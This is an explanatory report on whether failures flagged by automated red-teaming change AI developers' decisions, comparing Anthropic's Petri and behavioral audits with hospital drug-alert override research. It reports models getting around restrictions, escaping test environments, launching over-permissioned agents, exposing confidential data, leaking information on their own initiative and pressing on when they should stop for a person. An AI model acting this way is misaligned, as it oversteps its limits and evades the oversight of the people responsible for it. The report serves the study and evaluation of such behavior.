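# Do failures flagged by automated red-teaming change what AI developers decide?

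## What automated red-teaming produces and which decisions it can change

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before an enemy or an ordinary user does. The US military was using the term by the 1960s for exercises that modeled Soviet behavior, and computer security specialists later adopted it. Attacks on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consist mostly of text. A tester writes requests, or builds a fictional situation around the model, and looks for an answer or action that the developer does not want.

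Automated red-teaming uses AI models or programs to search for inputs and situations in which another AI model behaves badly, and its attraction is scale. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) looked at six exercises on AI models and found three kinds of team: hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or event visitors, and language models. Crowd workers on a time limit tended to return to whichever harm was easiest to provoke, and left harder areas untested. When language models do the attacking, the paper found, the main limits are the number of prompts and the computing power for retraining.

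Automated red-teaming produces failure cases, which are records, usually transcripts, of the tested model doing something unwanted. Software can now produce far more of these than people can read. A failure case can lead to a change only if someone reads it, takes it seriously and has the authority to act on it.

### One audit, step by step

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers a free tool called Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), whose design is a good guide to how such audits work. A researcher first writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to test in ordinary language. In one group of scenarios that Anthropic describes, the tested model is an agent inside a fictional organization with a routine job, such as summarizing documents for the next day's meeting. Deep in the files is evidence of wrongdoing, and the researcher wants to know whether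 the model will leak it on its own initiative.

A second AI model, the auditor, creates the test scenario, so the researcher does not have to write the files or build an email system. The auditor makes a plan, sets the tested model's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), writes the user's messages and invents the tools. When the tested model "sends" an email, the auditor makes up the result, and nothing leaves the simulation. If a line of attack fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. It can also prefill, which means writing part of the tested model's side of the conversation to see whether the model continues in the same way.

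A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on a list of behaviors, such as deceiving or flattering the user. Researchers sort and filter the transcripts by score and read some of the top-ranked ones. In its pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions against 14 models. It called the scores provisional and reported that the tool was most useful to people who both tracked the numbers and read the transcripts carefully.

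Anthropic tests its own models with a larger, private version of Petri called the "automated behavioral audit". It reports the results in system cards, the long documents on testing that accompany new models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, the private audit resembles Petri 2.0, a later release with extra measures to make scenarios look realistic, but has many more scenarios and scored behaviors. Anthropic keeps the details private because the scenarios might otherwise end up in future models' training data, allowing those models to recognize the test.

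In April the audit ran 2,300 sessions per model, from about 1,150 scenarios. By September both numbers had nearly doubled. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. Two versions of an earlier model took turns as auditor (Anthropic's term is "investigator"), so there were about twice as many sessions as scenarios. A single session can contain dozens of separate conversations because the auditor may rewind and restart. In some sessions the tested model had real tools on an isolated computer, and some scenarios continued real sessions in which a model had behaved recklessly. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that the audit still had its own section in the card for the next version, in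 November.

In September, the judge model scored every transcript on several dozen behaviors. Anthropic defines 60, and multiplying sessions by behaviors gives about 246,000 scores for one model. The actual number is slightly lower because the judge skips behaviors that could not occur in a given session. Most of these scores do not point to a failure. A conversation about personal finance also gets scores for harmful sexual content and political propaganda, so the averages depend heavily on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic treats the averages as useful mainly for comparing models.

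An audit therefore yields averages and transcripts, and either can change a decision. A developer can learn from an average that the new model cooperates with misuse slightly more than the old one, but has to read transcripts to find out what the model did and whether that behavior is concerning.

Anthropic reports that tests in the September alignment assessment, of which the audit was one part, generated tens of thousands of transcripts, and that experts read hundreds of them. That is roughly one in a hundred, if these round numbers are taken at face value. AI models did much of the remaining review.

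The decisions a case can change also depend on when it is found. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, and Anthropic tested throughout the later stages of training as well as at the end. A case found in an early snapshot can still influence the rest of training. If the same case turns up in the final snapshot, shortly before release, the developer has fewer easy options.

### The decisions a case can change

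Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming exercises informed different decisions, from internal reports and public disclosure to repairs. Their list of questions that an exercise should answer includes "Who is in charge of implementing the mitigation?" In system cards, the answer tends to be "we", so the last column of the table is inferred from the kind of work involved, and companies will differ.

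| Decision | What changes | Who probably makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | The model's own behavior, through new training data or different rewards | The team that trains the model |
| Add a safeguard | Software around the model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests | The safeguards or product team |
| Test further | What the developer knows about the failure | The researchers who ran the audit |
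| Delay | The date on which the model passes a release gate | Senior management |
| Restrict access | Who may use the model, and for what | Senior management, with security and policy staff |
| Accept and document | The written record | The team that writes the system card, with whoever approves the release |

A release gate is a check that a model must pass before more people use it, inside or outside the company. Some gates come before the public launch. For example, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to review the behavior of an early version of Mythos Preview before letting its staff use it widely, the first time it had done so.

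Some decisions in the table are much harder to get made than others. A researcher who finds a disturbing transcript can usually test further on their own authority. In the leaking scenarios, Anthropic's researchers varied one element at a time, for instance removing the model's explicit freedom to act or the leadership's part in the wrongdoing, and measured how much the behavior decreased. Delaying a launch requires agreement from people who may never have read a transcript.

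Restricting access has become an ordinary part of a release. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners. For its November models, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use the version with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organizations can apply for the more permissive one. These restrictions should not all be counted as successes for red-teaming in general, because Anthropic attributed the one on Mythos Preview largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws and did not attribute it to anything in the behavioral audit.

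That example shows why "acted on" needs a strict meaning. A failure case is acted on when a decision would have been different without it. By the company's own account of its reasons, Mythos Preview would have gone only to partners even without any of the audit's transcripts, so the audit's cases did not cause that restriction.

The test is harder to apply to the leaking scenarios. The follow-up experiments came after the Petri runs produced cases and may have been a response to them, but Anthropic had already described the behavior in an earlier system card, and its researchers might have run the same experiments anyway. An outsider cannot tell which is true, and sometimes the people involved cannot either.

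It makes sense to assess duplicate transcripts as a group. If forty transcripts document the same fault and the developer retrains the model in response, removing any one of them would not have changed that decision. Assessing each transcript separately would therefore lead to the mistaken conclusion that the developer acted on none of them.

"Accept and document" is hard to classify under this definition, because the case changes the published record but not the model or its release. It makes most sense to count such a case as considered and set aside. That can be the right decision, for instance when the failure is mild and the available fix would make the model worse at ordinary work, so a low share of cases acted on is not in itself evidence of negligence.

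### Clinical alerts as a comparison

Outsiders can rarely watch a developer respond to one failure case after another, but researchers can follow something similar in hospitals. A clinical alert is a software warning or reminder to a clinician about a particular patient. For example, when a doctor orders a drug, the software compares it with the patient's recorded allergies and other prescriptions, and a warning appears if there is a conflict. If the doctor then does what the alert recommends, the alert is accepted, and the acceptance rate is the share of alerts that are accepted. If the doctor dismisses the alert without following the recommendation, that is an override. An override is not necessarily a mistake, because the doctor may know that this patient has taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble. Alerts are a useful comparison because they are automatic warnings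 to busy experts and the software logs the response.

The comparison has limits. An alert concerns one patient and, typically, a decision the doctor is making at that moment, whereas an audit transcript can be long, arrives with thousands of others, and concerns a model that many people are responsible for. Acceptance also doesn't prove that the alert changed the decision, since a doctor who changes an order after an alert may have been about to change it anyway.

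### From a recorded case to a changed decision

Between the transcript and the decision there are three places where a case can drop out. People may never see it. They may see it and not believe it, because they suspect that the judge model misread the conversation, or that the tested model would behave differently outside a staged scenario. Or they may believe it, and nobody with the power to change anything does so. Written as a product of probabilities:

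P(change) = P(seen) × P(believed, once seen) × P(someone able to act does so, once believed)

"Seen" means that a person has read the case; a score from the judge model is not enough. Each later probability applies only to cases that passed the previous step, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

Suppose people see 40% of a hypothetical 1,000 failure cases, believe half of those they see, and act on half of those they believe. They then act on 100 cases. Of the other 900, they never see 600, see but don't believe 200, and believe but don't act on 100.

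Most of the losses in this example happen at the reading stage, but an equal proportional improvement at any stage raises the yield by the same amount. Doubling the chance of being seen, from 0.4 to 0.8, raises the yield from 100 to 200, and so does doubling the chance of either belief or action, from 0.5 to 1. A very low chance at one stage also limits what improving the others can achieve. If the chance of action were 0.05, a company whose staff read and believed every transcript would act on 50 cases, half as many as in the original example.

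A developer that changes one of these numbers cannot assume the others will stay the same. Suppose it asks its reviewers to work twice as fast, and they read twice as many cases but believe only a quarter of what they read, instead of half. The yield is 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 100, the same as before. Whether people respond this way has to be measured, and hospitals have more data on it than AI companies have published.

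The product also counts every case equally, even though a hundred changes that address the most dangerous transcripts matter more than three hundred that address flattery.

The calculation also starts from a case that a person or model has already recorded, so it leaves out failures that the audit never provokes. Anthropic says its September audit was weak in several areas, including very long tasks, scenarios with several AI agents, and conversations in languages other than English. It also acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught the recent incidents in which its models got past the boundaries of a test environment.

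## How often hospital warnings are overridden, and what they change anyway

Doctors override most of the drug warnings that hospital software shows them, and already did twenty years ago. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the research and found override rates between 49% and 96%.

Later reviews pooled override rates for one common type of alert, which warns that two drugs may be harmful in combination. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found an average override rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of averages compatible with the data) of 85% to 95%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*,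 found a lower average of 79.8%, with individual studies between 55% and 96%. In the 2024 analysis, nearly all the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so an average of 80% or 90% is a poor guide to the rate at any one hospital.

In 2020, doctors at a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, placed 92,272 drug orders, and the software raised 7,098 interaction alerts. The doctors overrode 6,551 of the alerts, or 92%, which is near the top of the range (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*).

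### Why an override is not an error

The Medina software prompted doctors for a reason when they overrode an alert. In 33% of overrides they chose "will monitor as recommended", and in another 27% they chose to adjust the dose as recommended. In 26% the patient had already tolerated the combination, and in 13% the doctor gave no reason.

The first two answers make up 60% of the overrides, and both describe doing something about the risk. If the doctors did what they said, more than half of the overridden alerts may have influenced care. Alanazi and colleagues did not check whether the doctors then monitored the patients or changed the doses, and a doctor in a hurry may pick the first plausible option on the list. O'Sullivan and colleagues also found that answers such as "will monitor" are little help in understanding why clinicians override alerts. The override rate can therefore understate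 the effect of an alert, but the log alone is not enough to tell by how much.

Other overrides happen because the alert is based on wrong information. At a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 interaction alerts that the system graded as very severe, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. About half of the alerts concerned one combination of blood thinners. Such alerts often appear when a doctor replaces one drug with another and the software still counts the old one as active, in which case overriding the alert is correct.

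To judge whether overrides were appropriate, researchers read the patients' records and compare each decision with criteria set in advance. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides. The share that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% overall, and from 0% to 95% for drug interactions alone. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but each research group wrote its own criteria, so this agreement does not make results comparable between studies.

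Whether an override is appropriate depends heavily on the type of alert, which the overall override rate doesn't show. Over three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. (Poly and colleagues list this hospital's rate as 46%, the bottom of their range, but the study itself reports 73%.) Reviewers approved of 98% of the overrides of duplicate-drug alerts and almost as many of the allergy overrides. When the software suggested a different drug because of a patient's weak kidneys, they approved of only 2% of the overrides.

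Even the clinicians who override alerts most often may have good reasons. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices whose software already screened out many unimportant drug interaction alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, a high share compared with other studies. Researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68% appropriate. The remaining third exposed patients to dangers including sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can be fatal.

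One group of researchers also looked for injuries after the overrides. Two pharmacists independently judged 2,448 overrides from six intensive care units in a Boston hospital and found 82% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know those verdicts, searched the records for injuries from the drugs. They found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

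That is good evidence that the pharmacists' judgments reflected real risk, but it does not show that accepting the alerts would have prevented the injuries. Of the 56 injuries that reviewers found, 52 could have had another cause. The definitions of an inappropriate override and an injury also overlap. Many of the alerts concerned drugs that disturb the heart's electrical rhythm. The pharmacists considered the patient's earlier heart tracing when they judged the override, and the other reviewers then counted a sufficiently abnormal tracing as an injury. A patient whose heart rhythm was already abnormal was therefore more likely both to have the override judged inappropriate and to be counted as injured afterward.

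Doctors may also accept alerts that are not useful. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers read the records behind 382 alerts, 200 of which doctors had overridden, and considered only 28 clinically relevant. Even if doctors had overridden none of those 28, 154 of the 182 alerts they did not override would have been irrelevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so these proportions do not apply to alerts in general, but they show that a hospital could raise its acceptance rate without improving patients' care.

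### What the alerts change

Override rates describe what clinicians do after an alert appears. Researchers need a comparison group to learn what clinicians would have done without it. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled the controlled trials of software that prompts clinicians toward recommended care. This software included alerts as well as reminders about vaccinations, tests and documentation. About 72% of the trials took place in outpatient clinics, so the results do not describe hospital wards alone.

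The analysis drew on 108 studies, 94 of them randomized, with 1,203,053 patients and 10,790 clinicians. On average, the software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). The gain was 4.4 points for prescribing and 6.8 for ordering tests. When Kwan and colleagues counted only the best result from each trial, the average gain rose to 8.5 points.

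The gains varied widely around the average, and in the most successful quarter of the trials they ranged from 10 to 62 points. Kwan and colleagues found that gains were about 14 points larger in trials in children's medicine, and about 3 points larger in trials where few patients had been receiving the recommended care beforehand. Neither characteristic explained much of the variation, and they conclude that achieving a worthwhile improvement is still largely trial and error.

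Patients' health changed much less than their care. In the 30 trials that measured outcomes such as reaching a blood pressure target or avoiding a bleed, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results lay between −0.7 and 1.9. This may be partly because the recommended step is often only loosely connected to the outcome.

Another possible explanation is that clinicians did not use the advice, but few trials report enough to check this. In 2022, researchers found 443 controlled studies that otherwise suited their analysis, but only 55 (12%) reported how often clinicians used the system. In those 55, clinicians used it about 34% of the times they could have, with a wide confidence interval of 23% to 47%. The result depended on what the trial counted. About two-thirds of clinicians tried the system at least once, but they responded to only about a quarter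 of individual prompts. These figures are not acceptance rates, because clinicians can use a system without following its advice. For most trials with a small effect, nobody can tell whether clinicians ignored good advice or followed advice that made little difference.

An alert can have an effect even if clinicians override it most of the time. Suppose 1,000 patients should receive a certain treatment, and 394 would receive it without an alert. (In the control groups that Kwan and colleagues analyzed, the median share was 39.4%.) An alert appears for each of the other 606 patients, and doctors override 548 of these alerts and accept 58. The override rate is 90%, but 452 patients receive the treatment instead of 394, a gain of 5.8 percentage points.

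The same calculation works for other alerts:

gain = (1 − b) × a × c

Here b is the share of patients who would receive the treatment without the alert, a is the acceptance rate, and c is the share of acceptances in which the treatment would not have been given without the alert. In the example, b is 0.394, a is about 0.096, and c is 1. If half of the doctors who accepted the alert would have remembered the treatment a minute later, c falls to 0.5 and the gain falls to 2.9 points, but the log is the same. If 90% of patients would receive the treatment without the alert, the same acceptance rate can add at most about one point. This is one reason to expect larger gains where care was already poor.

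The example is only an illustration, because Kwan and colleagues did not report override rates and some of the systems they analyzed did not interrupt the doctor at all. But in trials, drug-interaction alerts, the type with the very high override rates, also appear to change prescribing. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight comparative studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts had a modest effect on prescribing, roughly doubling the odds of the desired response, though the confidence interval only just excluded no effect. The studies did not show a significant reduction in the harmful interactions that the alerts were meant to prevent. Deaths were rare, at 0.14% with the alerts and 0.07% without, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few studies, the review cannot rule out either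 a worthwhile benefit to patients or harm.

### A kidney alert that may have done harm

Hospitals have tended to assume that an unnecessary alert takes a few seconds of a clinician's time and does no other harm. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested an alert that seemed especially safe. It told clinicians when a patient had acute kidney injury, a sudden drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. The condition often causes no symptoms, and clinicians record it in fewer than half of the hospital patients who have it, so alerting them seemed an obvious improvement.

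The software at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island detected the condition from blood tests and randomly assigned 6,030 patients to one of two groups. For the first group, it showed an alert when a clinician authorized to order treatment opened the patient's record, while for the second it only logged the alert. The alert included a link to a set of tests but no recommendation specific to the patient.

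Clinicians noticed the alerts and acted on some of them. They ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4% of patients in the alert group, against 34.8% in the other group, and recorded the kidney injury in 70% of cases, against 63%. They did not call in kidney specialists any more often. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. These rates were practically the same, in a trial designed to detect a drop of about a fifth.

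At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts (15.6%) died within 14 days, compared with 33 of 386 patients without alerts (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common among patients with alerts, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The extra deaths might also be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they chose the split between teaching and non-teaching hospitals after seeing the results, and researchers who divide their data in enough ways will eventually find a large difference. But a gap this large would rarely arise by chance in a single comparison. It shrank but remained after they adjusted for how ill the patients were, and the death rate without alerts matched the rate at the same hospitals two years earlier. They called the finding "hypothesis generating" and warned against attributing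 it to the hospitals' non-teaching status.

The researchers also looked for a mechanism that would explain the deaths but did not find one. Extra fluids can harm a patient with failing kidneys, but fluid use did not explain the deaths, and neither did the number of other alerts clinicians received. The researchers suggested that the alert might have distracted clinicians from more important work or pushed them to act when no action was needed, but the trial does not directly support either idea. It better supports the conclusion that an alert can change what clinicians do without improving the result, and that even a purely informational alert needs to be tested for harm.

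In 2022, Wilson presented a later randomized trial that used a more specific alert. Zoler reports in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* that the trial covered more than 5,000 patients who had acute kidney injury and were taking drugs that could make it worse. Clinicians who received the alert stopped more of those drugs, and one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. Favorable subgroup results call for as much caution as unfavorable ones. Still, the two trials together suggest that an alert is more useful when it identifies something specific the clinician can change.

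### How far the comparison with AI developers carries

A doctor often answers an alert in seconds and for one patient, while an AI developer can take days or weeks over a failure case and makes a decision that covers a class of behavior. The hospital research cannot be used to predict how a developer will respond, but it helps show which conclusions would be hasty.

Hospital reviewers approved of many overrides, which is another reason not to assume a developer is negligent if it acts on only a small share of its failure cases. A high share is not very reassuring either, since the developer might be acting on trivial cases because they are easy to fix, much as doctors went along with irrelevant alerts.

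Ignoring one case also does less harm in AI development, at least in principle. When a doctor wrongly dismisses an alert, alerts about other patients don't help that patient, but a developer who ignores one transcript of a fault can still notice the fault in another. Suppose each transcript independently has a 10% chance of leading to a fix. With 20 transcripts, the chance that at least one leads to a fix is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a team that dismisses one staged scenario as unrealistic will probably dismiss similar scenarios for the same reason, in which case the other 19 transcripts add little.

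The modest average gain in hospitals, 5.8 points, is an even weaker guide to the effect of automated red-teaming. It is an average over many separate decisions, because software that prompts doctors has to succeed again with each patient. A developer has to be convinced only once to retrain a model, and the change then reaches everyone who uses the new version. The benefit could be much larger than in a hospital, or zero if the fix fails.

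Having more time to review warnings should also help. The nearest hospital equivalent to a researcher studying flagged transcripts is perhaps the pharmacist who reviews overrides afterwards. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, or about 25 changes per 1,000 overrides reviewed. Prescribers had overridden the great majority of the original alerts, but they usually agreed when a person had looked at the case and proposed something specific. This suggests that a second reader can pick out of a long list of warnings the few that colleagues will act on. It does not show that doctors trust people more than software, because the pharmacists had selected the cases that most needed attention.

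A researcher at an AI company has more time than the pharmacist and can rerun the scenario with one detail changed, as Anthropic's researchers did with the leaking scenarios. This should make hasty misjudgments less of a problem for the transcripts that people read closely, but not for the tens of thousands that nobody reads.

Acting on a warning is also harder for AI developers than for doctors. A doctor who sees an alert can usually cancel the order immediately, but a researcher who reads a red-teaming transcript can't retrain the model or delay its release alone. Hospital acceptance rates mostly measure whether the person in charge of the decision finds the alert convincing, so they give little indication of what happens when the person who sees the warning has to convince others.

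The kidney trial's lesson, that responding to a warning can itself do harm, probably applies even more to AI developers. A doctor who orders unnecessary fluids affects one patient, while a developer who retrains a model because of a few alarming transcripts changes it for every user. Retraining may make the model refuse harmless requests, or make the alarming behavior harder to detect without removing it. Developers therefore have good reason to test the retrained model for new problems as well as the original one.

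The gap between better care and better health probably has a counterpart in AI. A developer can show fairly easily that a retrained model now passes the scenarios it used to fail, which is comparable to showing that doctors order more of the recommended tests. This doesn't show whether the model causes fewer problems in ordinary use. In the kidney trial, testing whether the alert improved patients' health took 6,030 patients and a comparison group whose doctors never saw the alert.

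## How the number of cases affects the response to each

A team that receives twice as many failure cases may not act on twice as many, because each case may get less attention. Hospital researchers use the term "alert fatigue" when clinicians respond less to alerts, which they attribute either to the total number of alerts or to the number of useless ones.

Alert fatigue can refer to two problems, overload and desensitization. In overload, clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, so they miss useful alerts among the useless ones. In desensitization, people respond less and less to an alert the longer they are exposed to it. A hospital with an overload problem should remove useless alerts, while one with a desensitization problem may do better to retire old alerts or change how they look. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. *Integrating clinical decision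 support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) defines alert fatigue as progressive desensitization in one place and as a reaction to high volume and poor targeting in another.

### A test of both explanations

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of each in the records of a network of health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, 112 doctors and nurse practitioners received 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug alerts from the network's software. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record, and suggested care such as a vaccination or a diabetes test. The drug alerts warned of allergies and harmful combinations. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year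 and accepted about 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

If overload was the cause, clinicians with more to sort through should have accepted a smaller share of their reminders. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' averages and found that acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (confidence interval 18% to 40%). This is a relative difference, such as 14% instead of 20%.

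Repetition mattered too. The researchers could not read a million alerts to find the useless ones, so they counted repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, and acceptance was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in that share. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no measurable difference, but annual totals are a crude measure of pressure because a part-time clinician can be just as rushed during a shift.

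To test desensitization, the researchers followed six reminders that the network introduced during the study. Only one started with a high acceptance rate that then fell. It concerned flu shots for older patients, and the researchers suspected that more patients had already had the shot elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are a small sample, and clinicians who were already dismissing thousands of others may have been desensitized to a new one from its first day. The result is therefore better evidence against growing desensitization to a particular reminder than against desensitization to reminders in general.

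Repeated reminders may lower overall acceptance partly because clinicians rarely accept the repeats themselves. After clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 88% of its repeats. If they had overridden every repeat, a rise in the share of repeats from 26% to 31% would have lowered overall acceptance by about 7%, without any change in how they treated new reminders. The measured drop was 10%, with a confidence interval of 5% to 14%. Repeats may therefore also make clinicians less responsive to other reminders, but these figures cannot establish that.

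Ancker and colleagues cite other research with mixed results. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and neither did a 2014 study by Bryant and colleagues. Ancker and colleagues cite two studies in support of overload. In one, on interactions with the blood thinner warfarin, the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. In the other, a randomized trial of public health messages, each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering the content by 41%. Another study they cite supports desensitization, because the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

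Comparisons between hospitals are a weak test of either explanation, because a hospital with many alerts probably also shows different kinds of alerts. And where clinicians already override nearly every alert, the override rate has little room to rise. For example, Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance of drug alerts fell with repetition, much as it did for reminders, but acceptance was so low to begin with that they could not rule out chance after adjusting for other factors.

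### When one more alert costs more than it adds

Suppose the 30% figure is a true effect, so that each additional reminder multiplies the chance of accepting any one of them by 0.7. With n reminders per visit, the total number of acceptances is then proportional to

n × 0.7^(n−1)

Two reminders produce 1.4 times as many acceptances in total as one, three produce 1.47 times as many, four produce 1.37 times as many, and ten produce only 0.40 times as many. The total peaks at three because a fourth reminder would lose more acceptances among the other three than it would add. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit, close to this peak. However, the peak's location is uncertain, with a confidence interval from two to five reminders.

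The calculation assumes that an association across clinicians is causal. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had sicker patients, for whom routine care was less urgent that day. Ignoring reminders may also create more of them, if the software repeats unfinished ones at the next visit. The same study found that clinicians accepted 91% more reminders for each additional drug alert per visit. Ancker and colleagues suspected that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of drugs they took, explained this result. A difference of that kind could also explain some of the 30%.

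### What happened when hospitals ranked or removed alerts

Hospitals that changed their alerts provide more direct evidence. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centers that used the same list of drug interactions. One center tiered its alerts, blocking orders for the most dangerous combinations, interrupting the doctor for moderately dangerous ones, and showing the least serious as information that needed no answer. The other center interrupted the doctor in the same way for every alert.

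Across 71,350 alerts, clinicians accepted 29% at the center that tiered alerts by severity and 10% at the center that did not. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but the tiered software did not let anyone continue with the order. The moderately severe alerts, with rates of 29% and 10%, are more informative because they interrupted clinicians at both centers. The difference suggests that people take a warning more seriously when the software does not present trivial ones in the same way, although the two centers may differ in many other respects.

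Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tried to reduce the number of alerts with a program called Clickbusters, in which staff reviewed existing alerts one by one. According to *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022), the center started with 419 different alerts, which together appeared 488,425 times a week. In two three-month rounds, participants reviewed 84 of them and cut the weekly total by more than 70,000, or about 15%. This gave clinicians substantially fewer alerts to attend to, but it does not show whether they responded better to the alerts that remained.

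A higher acceptance rate after a hospital removes alerts would not show that alert fatigue has fallen. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Acceptance doubled, from 7% to 14%. But suppose pharmacists had been accepting 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode. They would now accept 70 of 500, or 14%, without responding differently to any of the remaining alerts. To find out whether removing alerts reduces fatigue, a hospital has to compare responses to the alerts it kept, before and after the change.

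### Many transcripts, few readers

AI developers' tests can produce far more transcripts than their staff can read. For its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, and experts read hundreds or thousands of them. The whole investigation took many hundreds of hours of expert time. Even at an optimistic 20 minutes each, reading the behavioral audit's 2,300 sessions for a single model would take about 770 hours, which alone could use up the experts' time.

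Anthropic also sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarized them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers then reviewed summaries and related transcripts. This makes the collection manageable, but if a summary omits the only alarming step in a long transcript, a researcher will probably never open that transcript.

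If developers responded to the hospital findings by generating fewer transcripts, they would miss rare failures. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the most concerning behaviors, which emerged later, when employees used the model under monitoring. One reason Anthropic gave was that many of the worst behaviors are rare, so testers need a large number of transcripts to see them.

If a behavior occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, a set of 2,300 has only about a 21% chance of containing an example, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses inside the company, so this order of magnitude is realistic for real use. An audit designed to provoke such behavior should find it more often.

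A developer's tests can produce a rare failure that nobody reads. If a failure occurs in about one in 10,000 transcripts, a set of 30,000 would contain about three examples, but someone who read 300 at random would have about a 3% chance of seeing any of them. It therefore makes sense for a developer to generate many transcripts and show people only a few, if it has a good method of choosing them.

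### How grouping and ranking can hide a serious case

Developers can reduce the reading by grouping similar cases, such as transcripts that came from the same seed instruction or scored high for the same behavior. In its account of internal monitoring, Anthropic sorts incidents into classes such as getting around a restriction, launching another agent with too many permissions, or putting confidential data where outsiders could reach it. It gives a rough frequency for most classes and describes some of the incidents. A manager can read such a list in a few minutes.

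If the findings on repeated reminders apply here, it makes sense to cut near-duplicates first. But deciding what counts as a duplicate is harder. Two software bug reports are duplicates if they concern the same mistake in the code, so one correction fixes both. When a model deceives a user in two transcripts, the causes may be the same or unrelated, and the developer may not find out which until it retrains and retests the model. Meanwhile, it has to group transcripts by how similar they look.

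A group of similar failures can contain a few cases that are much worse than the rest. Employees who used the final version of Mythos Preview most often complained that it kept pursuing a task despite obstacles that should have made it stop and wait for a person. Anthropic thought this was probably a milder form of the reckless, high-stakes actions that worried it most. Someone who read a handful of typical examples and classed the whole group as merely annoying would have been right about most cases but missed the serious ones.

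Suppose a group has 600 cases, three of them serious, and a reviewer reads 20 at random. The reviewer has about a 90% chance of missing all three. Sorting the cases by severity and reading from the top should work much better, as long as the severity ratings are good. Reading a small random sample of the rest would help check the ratings.

Average scores can hide serious cases in the same way. The audit's scores run up to 10 and reflect both how often a behavior occurs and how bad it is. If 99 transcripts score 1 and one scores 10, the average is 1.09. If 80 score 1 and 20 score 2, the average is 1.2, which looks worse although nothing alarming happened. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had improved on its measure of reckless tool use, but warned that the model's rare reckless actions tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable models.

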